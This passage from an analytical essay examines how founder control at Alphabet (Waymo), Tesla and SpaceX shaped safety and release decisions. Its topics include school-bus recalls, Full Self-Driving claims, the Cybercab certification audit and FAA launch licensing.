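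The data are less informative about deaths. American drivers have about 1.2 fatalities per 100 million miles, so an average group of human drivers would have two or three in 220 million miles. That is too few for a precise comparison. Studies of founder control have the same problem because disasters are rare.

### School buses and recalls

A fleet with a low crash rate can still have a serious fault in a particular situation. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. In October NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses, which drivers must not do while children are getting on or off.

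Waymo said it had updated the software by mid-November to fix the problem, and in December it formally recalled more than 3,000 cars. But most of the incidents NHTSA later examined happened after November, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six.

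In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covered 2,895 cars, almost three-quarters of Waymo's fleet according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That may mean the software has improved, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. NHTSA had opened a separate investigation in January 2026, after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

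The school-bus problem barely shows up in crash statistics, because a car can pass a bus illegally many times without hitting anyone, so it is hard to judge Waymo's decision to stay in service from its overall record. Taking every car off the road could cause more crashes if passengers used human drivers instead, but Waymo could take the less drastic precaution of avoiding school routes at certain hours.

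The fault also matters more as the fleet grows. Claims Journal reported in October 2026 that Waymo planned to expand to 20,000 vehicles, about five times as many as it had then.

### Did founder control buy patience?

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes, mainly through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class A shares carry one vote and Class C shares carry none. They gave up their management jobs in December 2019 but remained directors. No one can replace the board without the support of at least one of the two founders.

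The case that founder control helped Waymo follows Goshen and Hamdani's argument about founders with long-term plans. Waymo lost money for years, and outside investors could not easily tell whether it would succeed. In November 2022 the hedge fund TCI told Alphabet to sharply reduce Waymo's losses. Alphabet kept funding Waymo, which later became the leading robotaxi service in the United States. GM, which had no controlling founder, closed its Cruise robotaxi programme after a serious setback.

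However, TCI owned only about 0.5% of Alphabet, so a board without a controlling founder could also have refused. Alphabet could afford to wait more easily than GM. It earned about $100 billion in 2024, while GM earned about $6 billion and expected to save more than $1 billion a year by ending its robotaxi work. GM had already funded Cruise for eight years, so a company without a controlling founder can also fund such work for a long time.

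Founder control also doesn't guarantee long-term funding. Page and Brin held a majority of Alphabet's votes when it closed Loon, which provided internet access from balloons, and Makani, which developed flying wind turbines. Waymo may have survived because managers thought its prospects were better.

An owner willing to fund losses may also be unwilling to delay a release. Alphabet's money gave Waymo's engineers time to test, but Cruise had billions of dollars too and still expanded before its software could handle the San Francisco crash safely. Waymo's decision not to rely on a human supervisor is a more direct explanation for its slow launch, because the car had to handle emergencies by itself before the company had anything to sell.

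A successful robotaxi could have destroyed Uber's business of connecting passengers with human drivers, but it posed much less of a threat to Google's search advertising. Waiting therefore looked riskier to Kalanick than to Page and Brin. Kalanick used his influence to launch without a permit, while Page and Brin, whose control was far more secure, supported a programme that waited. The founders' votes could protect either choice from other shareholders.

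## Tesla: driver assistance, robotaxis and a car without a steering wheel

Elon Musk has run the carmaker Tesla since 2008. Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning founded the company in 2003. Musk led its first major investment round a year later, and a 2009 legal settlement lets him call himself a co-founder. His shares carry no extra votes, so he needs other shareholders' support to win a shareholder vote, unlike Alphabet's founders, who can outvote all its other shareholders.

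### Musk's votes and his pay

In its amended annual report for 2025, Tesla put Musk's stake at 20.3%. Shares he already held made up about 12.8%. The rest were options from a 2018 pay award, which give him votes once he turns them into shares. An award that shareholders approved in November 2025 could give him 424 million more shares and raise his stake to about 29%, ignoring sales, deductions and new shares issued to others.

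A larger stake reduces the support Musk needs from everyone else:

| Musk's holding | Share of votes | Share of the other votes needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held at the end of 2025 | 12.8% | 42.7% |
| With the 2018 options | 20.3% | 37.3% |
| With the whole 2025 award | 28.8% | 29.8% |

These figures assume that every share votes.

Musk can vote each of the 12 blocks of shares in his 2025 award as soon as he earns it, but he must stay at Tesla for years to keep the shares. To earn each block, he has to reach a target for Tesla's market value and a growing number of operational targets. Eight of the 12 operational targets concern profit. The other four are 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million active subscriptions to Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, one million robots delivered and one million robotaxis in commercial operation.

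None of the targets concerns safety, so Musk can gain votes by putting more products into use. In Bebchuk and Kastiel's model, those votes are a private benefit that other shareholders don't receive. But he has some reason for caution, because he could lose a block if a serious accident lowered Tesla's market value.

Shareholders approved the award even though Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the voting advisers Glass Lewis and ISS opposed it, according to Outlook Business' *Tesla Shareholders Approve Elon Musk’s Record $1 Tn Pay Package*.

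### The board, Delaware and Texas

Tesla classes seven of its nine directors as independent. The other two are Musk and his brother Kimbal. One of the seven is JB Straubel, Tesla's former chief technology officer, whose company buys scrap from Tesla. Several directors have invested in businesses connected with other directors. The board decided these investments were too small to impair anyone's judgment.

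Outlook Business reported that shareholders voted in 2025 for annual elections of all directors. But Musk, Straubel and the chair, Robyn Denholm, won three-year terms in December 2026, according to 李 (2026), in *特斯拉股东支持马斯克薪酬，董事会主席获连任*. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*, reports that the federal securities regulator cleared a voluntary programme that automatically votes small investors' shares with the board. The programme may make small shareholders a more reliable source of support for the board.

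The main legal test of Musk's control came from his 2018 pay award. In January 2024, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that Musk, with about 22% of the votes, had controlled Tesla for the purposes of the award. It cancelled the award because he had not shown that it was fair. Shareholders approved the award again, but the court refused to change its decision.

The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025. It held that cancellation was the wrong remedy and gave Tesla $1 in damages. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) explains that the court avoided deciding whether the award was fair. Bell, Kristy and Grasso write in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* that the court also left open many questions about when a minority shareholder counts as controlling. Musk therefore regained options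 worth more than seven percentage points of the votes, despite the finding that he dominated the pay negotiations.

By then Tesla had moved its legal home to Texas. O'Kane (2025), in *Elon Musk’s $56B Tesla pay package restored by Delaware Supreme Court*, traces the move to Musk's anger over the case. In 2025 Texas let companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock before bringing a derivative suit, and Tesla adopted the full 3% that May. Richard Tornetta, who brought the Delaware case, had owned nine shares, while the new threshold was about 113 million shares at the end of the year.

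When Tesla adopted the threshold, a stake that large was worth roughly $30 billion, and only Musk and the fund managers Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street held one. One of the fund managers would therefore have to bring any oversight suit like the one against Boeing's directors. People injured by a Tesla can still sue the company on their own behalf.

### The 2016 hardware claim

Tesla announced in October 2016 that every new car had the hardware for full self-driving, at a safety level "substantially greater than that of a human driver". It began selling the future software as an option. Tesla had not yet developed that software, so nobody could know which sensors or computer it would need.

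The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that the claim had alarmed some of Tesla's engineers. According to an unnamed former employee, when someone asked Sterling Anderson, the head of the driver-assistance programme, how Tesla could use the name "Full Self-Driving", he replied, "This was Elon's decision." Anderson left the company two months after the announcement.

Ashok Elluswamy, who later ran the driver-assistance software team, testified that the car in the promotional video Tesla released at the time had followed a route mapped in advance. He said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build rather than what customers could already use.

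The hardware claim turned out to be wrong. Tesla began replacing the computers in these cars in 2019, and Musk acknowledged in January 2025 that owners who had bought the option would need another upgrade. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Tesla did not release a driverless car with the 2016 announcement, but it committed itself to making one work with the sensors it had already sold.

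### Removing the radar

Tesla stopped fitting radar to new cars in May 2021 and soon began disabling it in existing ones, leaving the driver-assistance software to rely on cameras. This removed a safeguard, because radar can measure the distance to an object when rain or bright sunlight obscures a camera's view.

InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* summarises a 2023 Washington Post investigation into the removal of radar. Former employees told the Post that some engineers were "aghast" and asked a trusted former executive how to change Musk's mind, but Musk overruled them. The Post also reported that crashes, near misses and other mistakes increased afterwards, citing interviews with nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts.

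The former employees who described the override spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. Their account is plausible, but the Post's interviews do not include crash rates from before and after the change. If the account is right, the engineers could not veto the change and doubted that an ordinary objection would work.

Musk replied that the radar was poor. He said at the time that its quality frustrated him and that a high-resolution unit would improve the system. He also argued that software should trust the cameras when the signals conflicted, because cameras were more precise. Unreliable radar can make a car brake for a harmless object, such as a bridge.

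The public evidence on removing radar is mixed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested the camera-based emergency braking in 2021 and restored the top safety award it had withdrawn from the Model 3, which suggests that cameras could handle a standard braking test. In February 2022 NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after 354 complaints of unexpected braking on ordinary roads in cars from 2021 and 2022. Neither the test nor the complaints isolate the effect of removing radar.

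### Wider use of Full Self-Driving

Tesla sold two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot kept a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, mainly on highways. Full Self-Driving (FSD) could also turn, change lanes and respond to traffic lights on city streets. Both required the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over.

Tesla gave a test version of FSD to a small group of drivers in October 2020. It later admitted more drivers, who needed a minimum score for how safely they drove. In November 2022 Musk announced that anyone in North America who had bought the software could use it, and Tesla dropped the minimum score. The number of users grew from about 160,000 in September to about 400,000 by the end of the year.

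In 2021, Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, said publicly that Tesla should fix "basic safety issues" before expanding the software to more drivers and streets, but her agency can only make recommendations. Some former Tesla employees told the Washington Post that engineers had to release software before it was ready. One former test operator, whom Tesla fired in February 2022, said on the record that the company was "nowhere close" to a finished product.

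Two recalls provide firmer evidence. In February 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because it had designed FSD to roll slowly through some stop signs. A year later it recalled about 363,000 because the software could break traffic laws at intersections, for example by going straight from a turn-only lane. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but changed the software. These faults had reached hundreds of thousands of people even though Tesla had tested the software on a smaller group of drivers first.

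### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA had begun investigating more than two years earlier, after Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla updated the software to make warnings more prominent and to temporarily block drivers who repeatedly ignored them from using Autopilot.

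NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a part. The agency immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because it knew of 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. Owners also had to turn on part of the remedy themselves and could easily turn it off.

Software updates make this kind of recall cheap and fast, which helps safety, but they can leave the underlying design unchanged. Like a Tesla driver, Uber's operator in Tempe had to supervise a car that seldom needed help, and warnings do not remove the temptation to look away.

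### The Benavides verdict

A Florida crash in April 2019 led to the largest verdict over Autopilot. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and looked for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The car ran through a stop sign at the end of a road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

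In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. The injured man and Benavides' family argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

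The jury decided the case more than six years after the crash. Drivers kept using the system during that time, so the threat of damages could influence Tesla's decisions only if the company expected to lose.

### Robotaxis in Austin

On 22 June 2025 Tesla began selling rides in Austin, Texas, in Model Y cars that drove themselves. An employee sat in the passenger seat, ready to intervene if needed. The passengers were mostly invited investors, analysts and influencers, according to Fortune (2025). NHTSA contacted Tesla the next day about videos of the cars driving erratically.

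A group of Texas lawmakers had asked Tesla to wait until September, when a new state law on driverless cars was due to take effect. Tesla went ahead, as the existing law allowed. It limited the danger by carrying invited riders in a small service area with an employee seated in the car. Tesla removed that employee from some cars in January 2026. By late 2026 it operated in seven US cities, according to Tesla's *Building a World of Amazing Abundance* (2026).

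Tesla did not need NHTSA's approval to start the service, but the agency could ask questions. In May 2025 it sent Tesla a detailed request for information about the planned service, with answers due three days before the launch. Bloomberg Law's *US Auto Safety Regulator Sought Tesla Robotaxi Ride Last Month* (2025) reports that on 1 July the agency asked to ride in the cars and to know the size of the fleet. In October 2026 the agency opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis sped through active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes.

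### The Cybercab and self-certification

Tesla designed its two-seat Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography *Elon Musk* describes a 2022 meeting in which senior designers and engineers proposed including controls that Tesla could remove later. Their concern was partly commercial, since regulators might keep a car without controls off the road. Musk rejected the proposal, saying, "We're going to take that risk." Isaacson names the participants, so this override is better supported than the one over radar.

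Under US self-certification, NHTSA writes standards for parts such as brakes, mirrors and lights. The manufacturer decides which standards apply, runs the tests it considers necessary and certifies that the car complies. It breaks the law if it certifies a car when, with reasonable care, it would have known that the certificate was materially false or misleading.

Tesla certified the Cybercab itself and began paid rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit covers 1,000 cars, though Tesla started the service with a small number. The agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards do not apply to a car with no driver.

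Tesla's main defence is probably that rules about what a driver must see or press make little sense when there is no driver, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*. But the brake standard requires "a foot control", and NHTSA told Google in 2016 that a self-driving car without one would need an exemption or a rule change. NHTSA has since proposed dropping the requirement for cars that people never drive. The proposal supports Tesla's view that the rule is outdated, but also suggests that it still applies.

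On 10 September NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. In one request, NHTSA asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to pass the tests, which could violate a separate ban on disabling required safety equipment. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. It then marked its whole reply confidential (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*), so outside engineers cannot check the answers, though NHTSA can read them. NHTSA had published no findings from the audit by early November.

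Tesla kept the service running during the audit and in October still aimed to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). Self-certification therefore let Tesla act on its own reading of the law while the regulator was still deciding whether it agreed with that reading.

### Zoox's exemption

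Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, tried the same approach first. In 2022 it certified a vehicle without human controls, and NHTSA began investigating. After about two years of disagreement, Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). NHTSA ended the investigation in 2025 by allowing Zoox to run demonstration rides. One condition was that Zoox remove or cover any claim that its vehicles met all federal standards, according to Just Auto.

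Zoox then applied for an exemption that would let it charge passengers. NHTSA asked for public comments in the spring of 2026 and granted the exemption on 31 July. It lasts two years, covers parts of eight standards and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* requires Zoox to get further authorisations as its technology develops. Zoox had to show that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied with the standards.

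Axios reports that Musk's strategy depends on building millions of Cybercabs, which would be impossible under Zoox's limit. Tesla therefore had a strong commercial reason not to apply. It may also expect NHTSA to finish changing the rules before the audit causes trouble. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, told investors that the company had "a great relationship" with the agency's head.

Neither Zoox's exemption nor Tesla's audit shows whether the software drives safely. In its Zoox decision, NHTSA noted that it has no performance requirements for software that replaces a human driver, and that it cannot demand a higher level of safety from such software when deciding on an exemption. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes a former Cruise executive who thinks this makes it easier for Tesla to certify its camera-only system. Tesla could therefore win the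 argument over pedals, or fit pedals to every Cybercab, without showing that its software drives safely, which is the more important safety question.

NHTSA has started a three-year project to develop the first performance standards for self-driving software. In the meantime, the agency can order a recall if it finds a dangerous defect.

### Type approval in Europe

Under European type approval, a manufacturer must submit a new model or system to a national authority, which checks it against common rules before customers can use it. If the rules do not yet cover a technology, one country can approve it provisionally and other countries can choose to accept that decision.

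The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, handled Tesla's application for the supervised version of FSD. In November 2025 Tesla urged its supporters to contact RDW, which asked them to stop and said the messages would not affect its timetable. The agency approved the system for Dutch roads in April 2026, after more than a year and a half of testing. American buyers had been able to use FSD since November 2022.

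The Netherlands approved FSD after the 2022 and 2023 recalls, so Dutch drivers were never exposed to the faults behind them, but they also went without any safety benefit FSD offered. The US and Dutch releases were more than three years apart even though Musk had the same influence at Tesla throughout, which shows how much the timing of a release can depend on the regulator. The approval from RDW, the Dutch regulator, covers a system that relies on an attentive driver, not driverless Cybercabs.

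### Does earlier release save lives?

Musk has argued since 2016 that delaying the release of driver assistance can kill people. In a plan published that July, he wrote that Autopilot, if used correctly, was already safer than a person driving alone, and that it would therefore be "morally reprehensible to delay release" out of fear of bad press or lawsuits.

The argument is sound if the software is safer. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so a system that prevented a tenth of those deaths would save 4,000 lives. But a small fleet would save very few. A fleet of 1,000 Cybercabs, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 36.5 million miles a year. Human drivers would cause about 0.4 deaths over that distance, so even a perfect Cybercab fleet would save less than one life every two years. The case for releasing the first cars early therefore depends on whether doing so makes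 a much larger safe fleet possible sooner.

Tesla supports its claim with crash rates. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with one for every 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it and one for every 702,000 miles for all US vehicles. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, and its Autopilot figure includes those where the system switched off within five seconds before impact.

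The national average is a poor comparison because it includes older cars and different drivers. Teslas driven without Autopilot went 41% further between crashes than the average vehicle. Comparing Teslas driven with and without Autopilot is better, but people use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

Suppose a car crashes once every 3 million miles on highways and once every 600,000 miles elsewhere, whether a person or the software is driving.

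| Who is driving | Share of miles on highways | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 95% | 2.5 million |
| Person | 30% | 0.8 million |

In this example, the software appears three times as safe even though it makes no difference. Tesla's reported gap is about six to one, so a mix of roads like this one would not explain all of it. Drivers may also turn Autopilot off in bad weather or heavy traffic, so that some of the most dangerous miles are counted as driving without it.

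In November 2025 Tesla published separate figures for FSD, which showed one major collision about every 5 million miles, compared with one about every 700,000 miles for the average American driver. These figures still measure the software and a supervising driver together. A crash that the driver prevents by taking over does not count against the software. A Cybercab passenger has no steering wheel or brake pedal, so Tesla cannot use the supervised record to show that the car is safe without a supervising driver.

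Federal data are too incomplete to show how safe Tesla's driving software is. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, citing 58 reports that included 14 crashes. The investigation covered about 2.9 million cars, but the agency did not say how many miles they had driven with the software on. PBS reports that NHTSA has also investigated why Tesla reported some crashes late. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. During 2025 Tesla also withheld its descriptions of robotaxi crashes from the public, so outsiders could not tell who was at fault.

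A good test would compare the crash rate of driverless Teslas with that of human drivers on the same roads, as Waymo does for its own cars. Comparing deaths alone would take too long. Even if no one died, Tesla would need about 250 million driverless miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the human average. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take almost seven years to cover that distance. Injuries and airbag deployments are common enough that comparing them would take much less time, if Tesla published the crashes and the miles together.

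## SpaceX: rockets that need a licence and a chatbot that does not

Musk can outvote all the other shareholders combined at SpaceX, the rocket company he founded in 2002, whereas at Tesla he needs others to vote with him. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok and had merged with the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX now releases both rockets, which need a federal licence, and AI models, which don't. The best-documented Grok incidents happened before the purchase, when Musk already controlled xAI.

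### Votes, directors and lawsuits

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its prospectus filed nine days before trading began, gives the terms of its June 2026 share offering. Public investors bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Musk owns most of them. The prospectus gave him 82.4% of the votes after the offering, or 82.3% if the banks running it used their option to buy extra shares. SpaceX later reported that they had used it in full, so 82.3% is the better figure. Earlier, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put his share at roughly 79%, and Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put it at 85.1%.

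Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors by themselves, as long as any Class B shares exist. A Class B share normally turns into a Class A share when its owner sells it. The prospectus's figures imply that people other than Musk hold roughly 0.6 billion Class B shares, out of about 13 billion shares in total. If they kept theirs, Musk could cut his stake to about 5% of the company by selling shares and still choose most of the board.

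Only a vote of the Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. SpaceX's board therefore lacks the usual last resort against a dangerous release decision, which is to dismiss the chief executive. Boeing's board did so, though late. As a controlled company, SpaceX also plans to operate without fully independent pay and nominating committees.

A shareholder needs 3% of the stock, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, to bring a derivative suit or to propose most kinds of resolution. Texas law allows both thresholds. A proposer must also solicit support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so a proposer cannot meet this requirement without soliciting his support.

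Shareholders must first take a dispute to the Texas Business Court. It goes to compulsory arbitration only if another court makes a final decision not to transfer it there. Shareholders also give up jury trials and class actions. None of these terms stops a person injured by a rocket from suing. CII (2026), an association of institutional investors, objected in a letter to the company that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" in its governance.

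Musk also has a financial reason to want Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, to fly soon. Semafor reports that he will receive another billion shares if SpaceX establishes a colony of a million people on Mars.

### What a launch licence covers

American companies need a licence from the FAA to launch a rocket or bring a spacecraft back to Earth. The licence protects people and property not involved in the launch, and leaves the company responsible for whether the rocket reaches orbit. It also requires the company to carry insurance for damage to those people and their property.

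Federal rules limit the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public to 1 in 10,000 per launch. To estimate it, engineers list the ways a flight could fail. For each failure i they estimate its probability, pᵢ, and the average number of casualties it would cause, cᵢ. They then add up the products:

expected casualties = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

A 10% chance of a break-up that would cause 0.001 casualties on average reaches the FAA's limit of 0.0001 expected casualties. If the debris would fall on empty sea, the FAA can license a rocket even when it is quite likely to explode. SpaceX can therefore test Starship by flying it, losing some vehicles and changing the design.

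The limit applies to each launch, so the total risk allowed in a year rises with the number of launches. *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026) reports that in May 2025 the FAA raised the number of Starship launches allowed from Texas from five to 25 a year, and that SpaceX is planning up to 76 a year. If every launch carried the maximum risk allowed, five launches a year would mean one expected casualty every 2,000 years, and 76 would mean one about every 130 years. Those risks are small if the estimates are right, but a new rocket has no long record from which to estimate how it fails.

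After a serious failure, the FAA can require an investigation before the next launch. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) lists some of the nine events that can trigger one, including debris outside the planned area and the failure of a safety-critical system. The company leads the investigation, and the FAA oversees it and approves the report. As with Boeing, the regulator relies heavily on the company's own engineers.

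### December 2020: a launch after the FAA refused

SpaceX wanted to fly SN8, an early Starship prototype, to an altitude of about 12.5 kilometres in December 2020. It asked the FAA for a waiver to exceed the maximum allowed public risk. The FAA refused, and SpaceX launched anyway on 9 December. The rocket exploded on landing, but nobody was hurt. The FAA disclosed the violation two months later, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA approves Starship test after saying SpaceX violated safety rules*.

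Fox Business' *SpaceX ignored multiple FAA warnings about December Starship launch*, which draws on documents obtained by The Verge, reports that the FAA had rejected SpaceX's modelling of the weather and launch because the shockwave from an explosion might endanger people in nearby homes. An FAA inspector at the site warned throughout the launch process that SpaceX risked violating its licence. SpaceX staff reportedly believed the inspector lacked the latest information, and the company had complained that the FAA's software was sometimes too conservative.

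It is unclear whether Musk took part in the decision. FAA investigators could not determine whether the violation was intentional. The head of the agency's space division wrote to SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, that the company had used methods that "appeared to be hastily developed to meet a launch window".

The FAA halted launches for seven weeks, required an investigation and wrote the resulting changes into the next licence. The halt probably delayed SpaceX by less than seven weeks, since the company test-fired its next prototype in January and had planned to launch it only about a week before the FAA approved the flight on 2 February 2021. Musk still complained on Twitter that under the FAA's rules "humanity will never get to Mars".

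Jared Zambrano-Stout, a former FAA official, wrote that SpaceX had taken "a calculated risk with your life and property" and that there seemed to be no repercussions. A company willing to break its licence can launch once without permission, but unlike OceanGate, it can't do so unnoticed, and it needs the same agency's permission for the next flight.

### April 2023: the launch pad

The first complete Starship, with its Super Heavy booster, lifted off from Texas on 20 April 2023. The foundation of the launch pad broke up under the engines, throwing debris and sand into the air. The rocket later left its planned path. Its automatic safety system gave the command to destroy it, but the vehicle broke up only after "an unexpected delay", according to an FAA letter to SpaceX.

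SpaceX had known the pad was risky. Musk wrote on Twitter in 2020 that he hoped to do without a flame diverter, the structure that channels exhaust away from a rocket, and that this could be a mistake. After the launch he wrote that a water-cooled steel plate had not been ready in time, and that the company had wrongly expected the concrete to survive one flight. SpaceX chose not to wait for the plate, and the FAA licensed the launch without it.

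The delay in destroying the rocket was arguably the more serious fault, because the FAA's estimate of where debris will land depends on the safety system working. The investigation led to 63 corrective actions, including a stronger pad and more testing of that system. The licence had covered only one launch, so SpaceX had to apply to change it and show what it had fixed.

Starship flew again on 18 November, 212 days after the first attempt. Much of that time went into rebuilding. Musk said in early September that the rocket was ready and needed only FAA approval, so regulators caused at most about ten weeks of the delay.

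### The 2024 fines

In September 2024 the FAA proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 over two 2023 launches from Florida, one of a Falcon 9 rocket and one of the larger Falcon Heavy. The agency alleged that in June SpaceX used an unapproved control room and skipped a required readiness check two hours before launch, and that in July it used an unapproved propellant farm (FAA, 2024). SpaceX had applied for permission in each case but went ahead before getting it.

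Einhorn (2024) reports in *Musk slams FAA fine on SpaceX, threatens to sue for ‘regulatory overreach’* that Musk called the proposed fine "lawfare" and threatened to sue. Shepardson reported that SpaceX told Congress the FAA's space office lacked the resources to review licences on time and spent effort on matters unrelated to public safety. The complaint about resources may well be fair, but it doesn't explain why the company should decide which approvals it can skip.

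The FAA's power to block the next launch matters far more to SpaceX than its power to fine. A fine of $633,009 equals about 18 minutes of the $18.67 billion in 2025 revenue that Axios reports for the combined business. SpaceX paid an earlier penalty of $175,000 for not submitting safety data before a 2022 launch, according to The Star's *FAA seeks to fine SpaceX $633,000 over 2023 launch requirements* (2024).

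### The 2025 break-ups

Starship's seventh flight exploded over the Caribbean on 16 January 2025. Air traffic controllers closed part of the airspace for 86 minutes, and at least 21 aircraft appear to have turned suddenly to leave or avoid it, according to *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026). One aircraft with 283 passengers was running low on fuel, so its pilot declared an emergency and crossed the debris zone to land. Fragments fell across an area nearly the size of New Jersey. Some landed on beaches and roads in the Turks and Caicos Islands and damaged a car, but nobody was injured.

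Some air traffic controllers learned of the Starship explosion from pilots. FLYING's *SpaceX Waited to Alert FAA About Starship Explosion* describes a report that SpaceX took 15 minutes to notify the FAA. SpaceX denied the report and said no aircraft had been at risk.

The Air Line Pilots Association asked the FAA to suspend the tests until SpaceX had found and fixed the cause. On 26 February the FAA cleared the next flight while the investigation was still open. A practice dating from the first Trump administration allows this if the rocket's safety systems worked properly during the failure. Flight 8 exploded on 6 March, also over the Caribbean. FLYING's *FAA Approves SpaceX Starship Return to Flight With New Safety Considerations* reports that 171 departures were late by an average of 28 minutes, 28 flights diverted and 40 went into holding patterns.

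SpaceX attributed the two failures to different causes, so completing the investigation of the first might not have prevented the second. But waiting for it to finish would have kept a second experimental rocket away from the same air routes for longer.

The FAA cleared Flight 9 before closing its investigation of Flight 8, as Spaceflight Now's *FAA clears SpaceX to launch its 9th Starship super heavy rocket* reported. This time it closed airspace in advance, extended the hazard area from about 885 to 1,600 nautical miles, and required SpaceX to launch outside peak hours. British officials had asked for a different flight path or other precautions to protect the UK's Caribbean territories. The booster and the upper stage blew up on 27 May, but far fewer aircraft were disrupted. One diverted and another waited 24 minutes.

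The FAA never suspended Starship's licence over these failures. It mainly changed where and when other aircraft could fly, which moved part of the burden of testing from SpaceX to airlines and their passengers.

Musk was also advising President Trump in early 2025, while his Department of Government Efficiency cut staff across federal agencies, which raises the suspicion that he influenced the FAA's approvals. Vogell and colleagues don't show that he did, and the policy of clearing a flight during an open investigation was already several years old. But a founder with that much political influence can weaken an outside check without breaking any rule.

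### Starship in 2026

On 8 January 2026 the FAA warned aircraft operators that rocket launches could "significantly reduce safety". According to ProPublica, the FAA has issued about 245 such alerts in two decades, and this was the first to deal with launches and re-entries. The agency advised airlines to carry enough fuel for unexpected waits.

The FAA has also studied new Starship flight paths over Florida and Mexico. In its decision, the agency expects affected aircraft to be delayed by about 40 minutes on average, and some by up to two hours. The pilots' union had argued that SpaceX should not test Starship over densely populated areas until the rocket was more reliable.

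A redesigned Starship flew on 22 May 2026. Its booster failed to restart all its engines and hit the Gulf of Mexico hard. The FAA required an investigation, though it had no reports of injury or damage to public property. SpaceX sold its shares to the public while Starship was grounded, even though its prospectus described Starship as essential to its growth. The FAA closed the review on 13 July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026).

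In September the FAA licensed Starship's first attempt to reach orbit (Aviation Week, *FAA Clears SpaceX For Starship 14 Flight*). SpaceX had said the ship would enter orbit only if it was healthy. On 28 September one of its six engines shut down early, and the company's commentator announced that it would stay on a suborbital path. Controllers then reconsidered, and Starship reached orbit and released its satellites (Foust, 2026, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*). The controllers may have had good data for changing their minds, but they decided within minutes, and a large ship that can't restart its engines in orbit may come down almost anywhere along its path.

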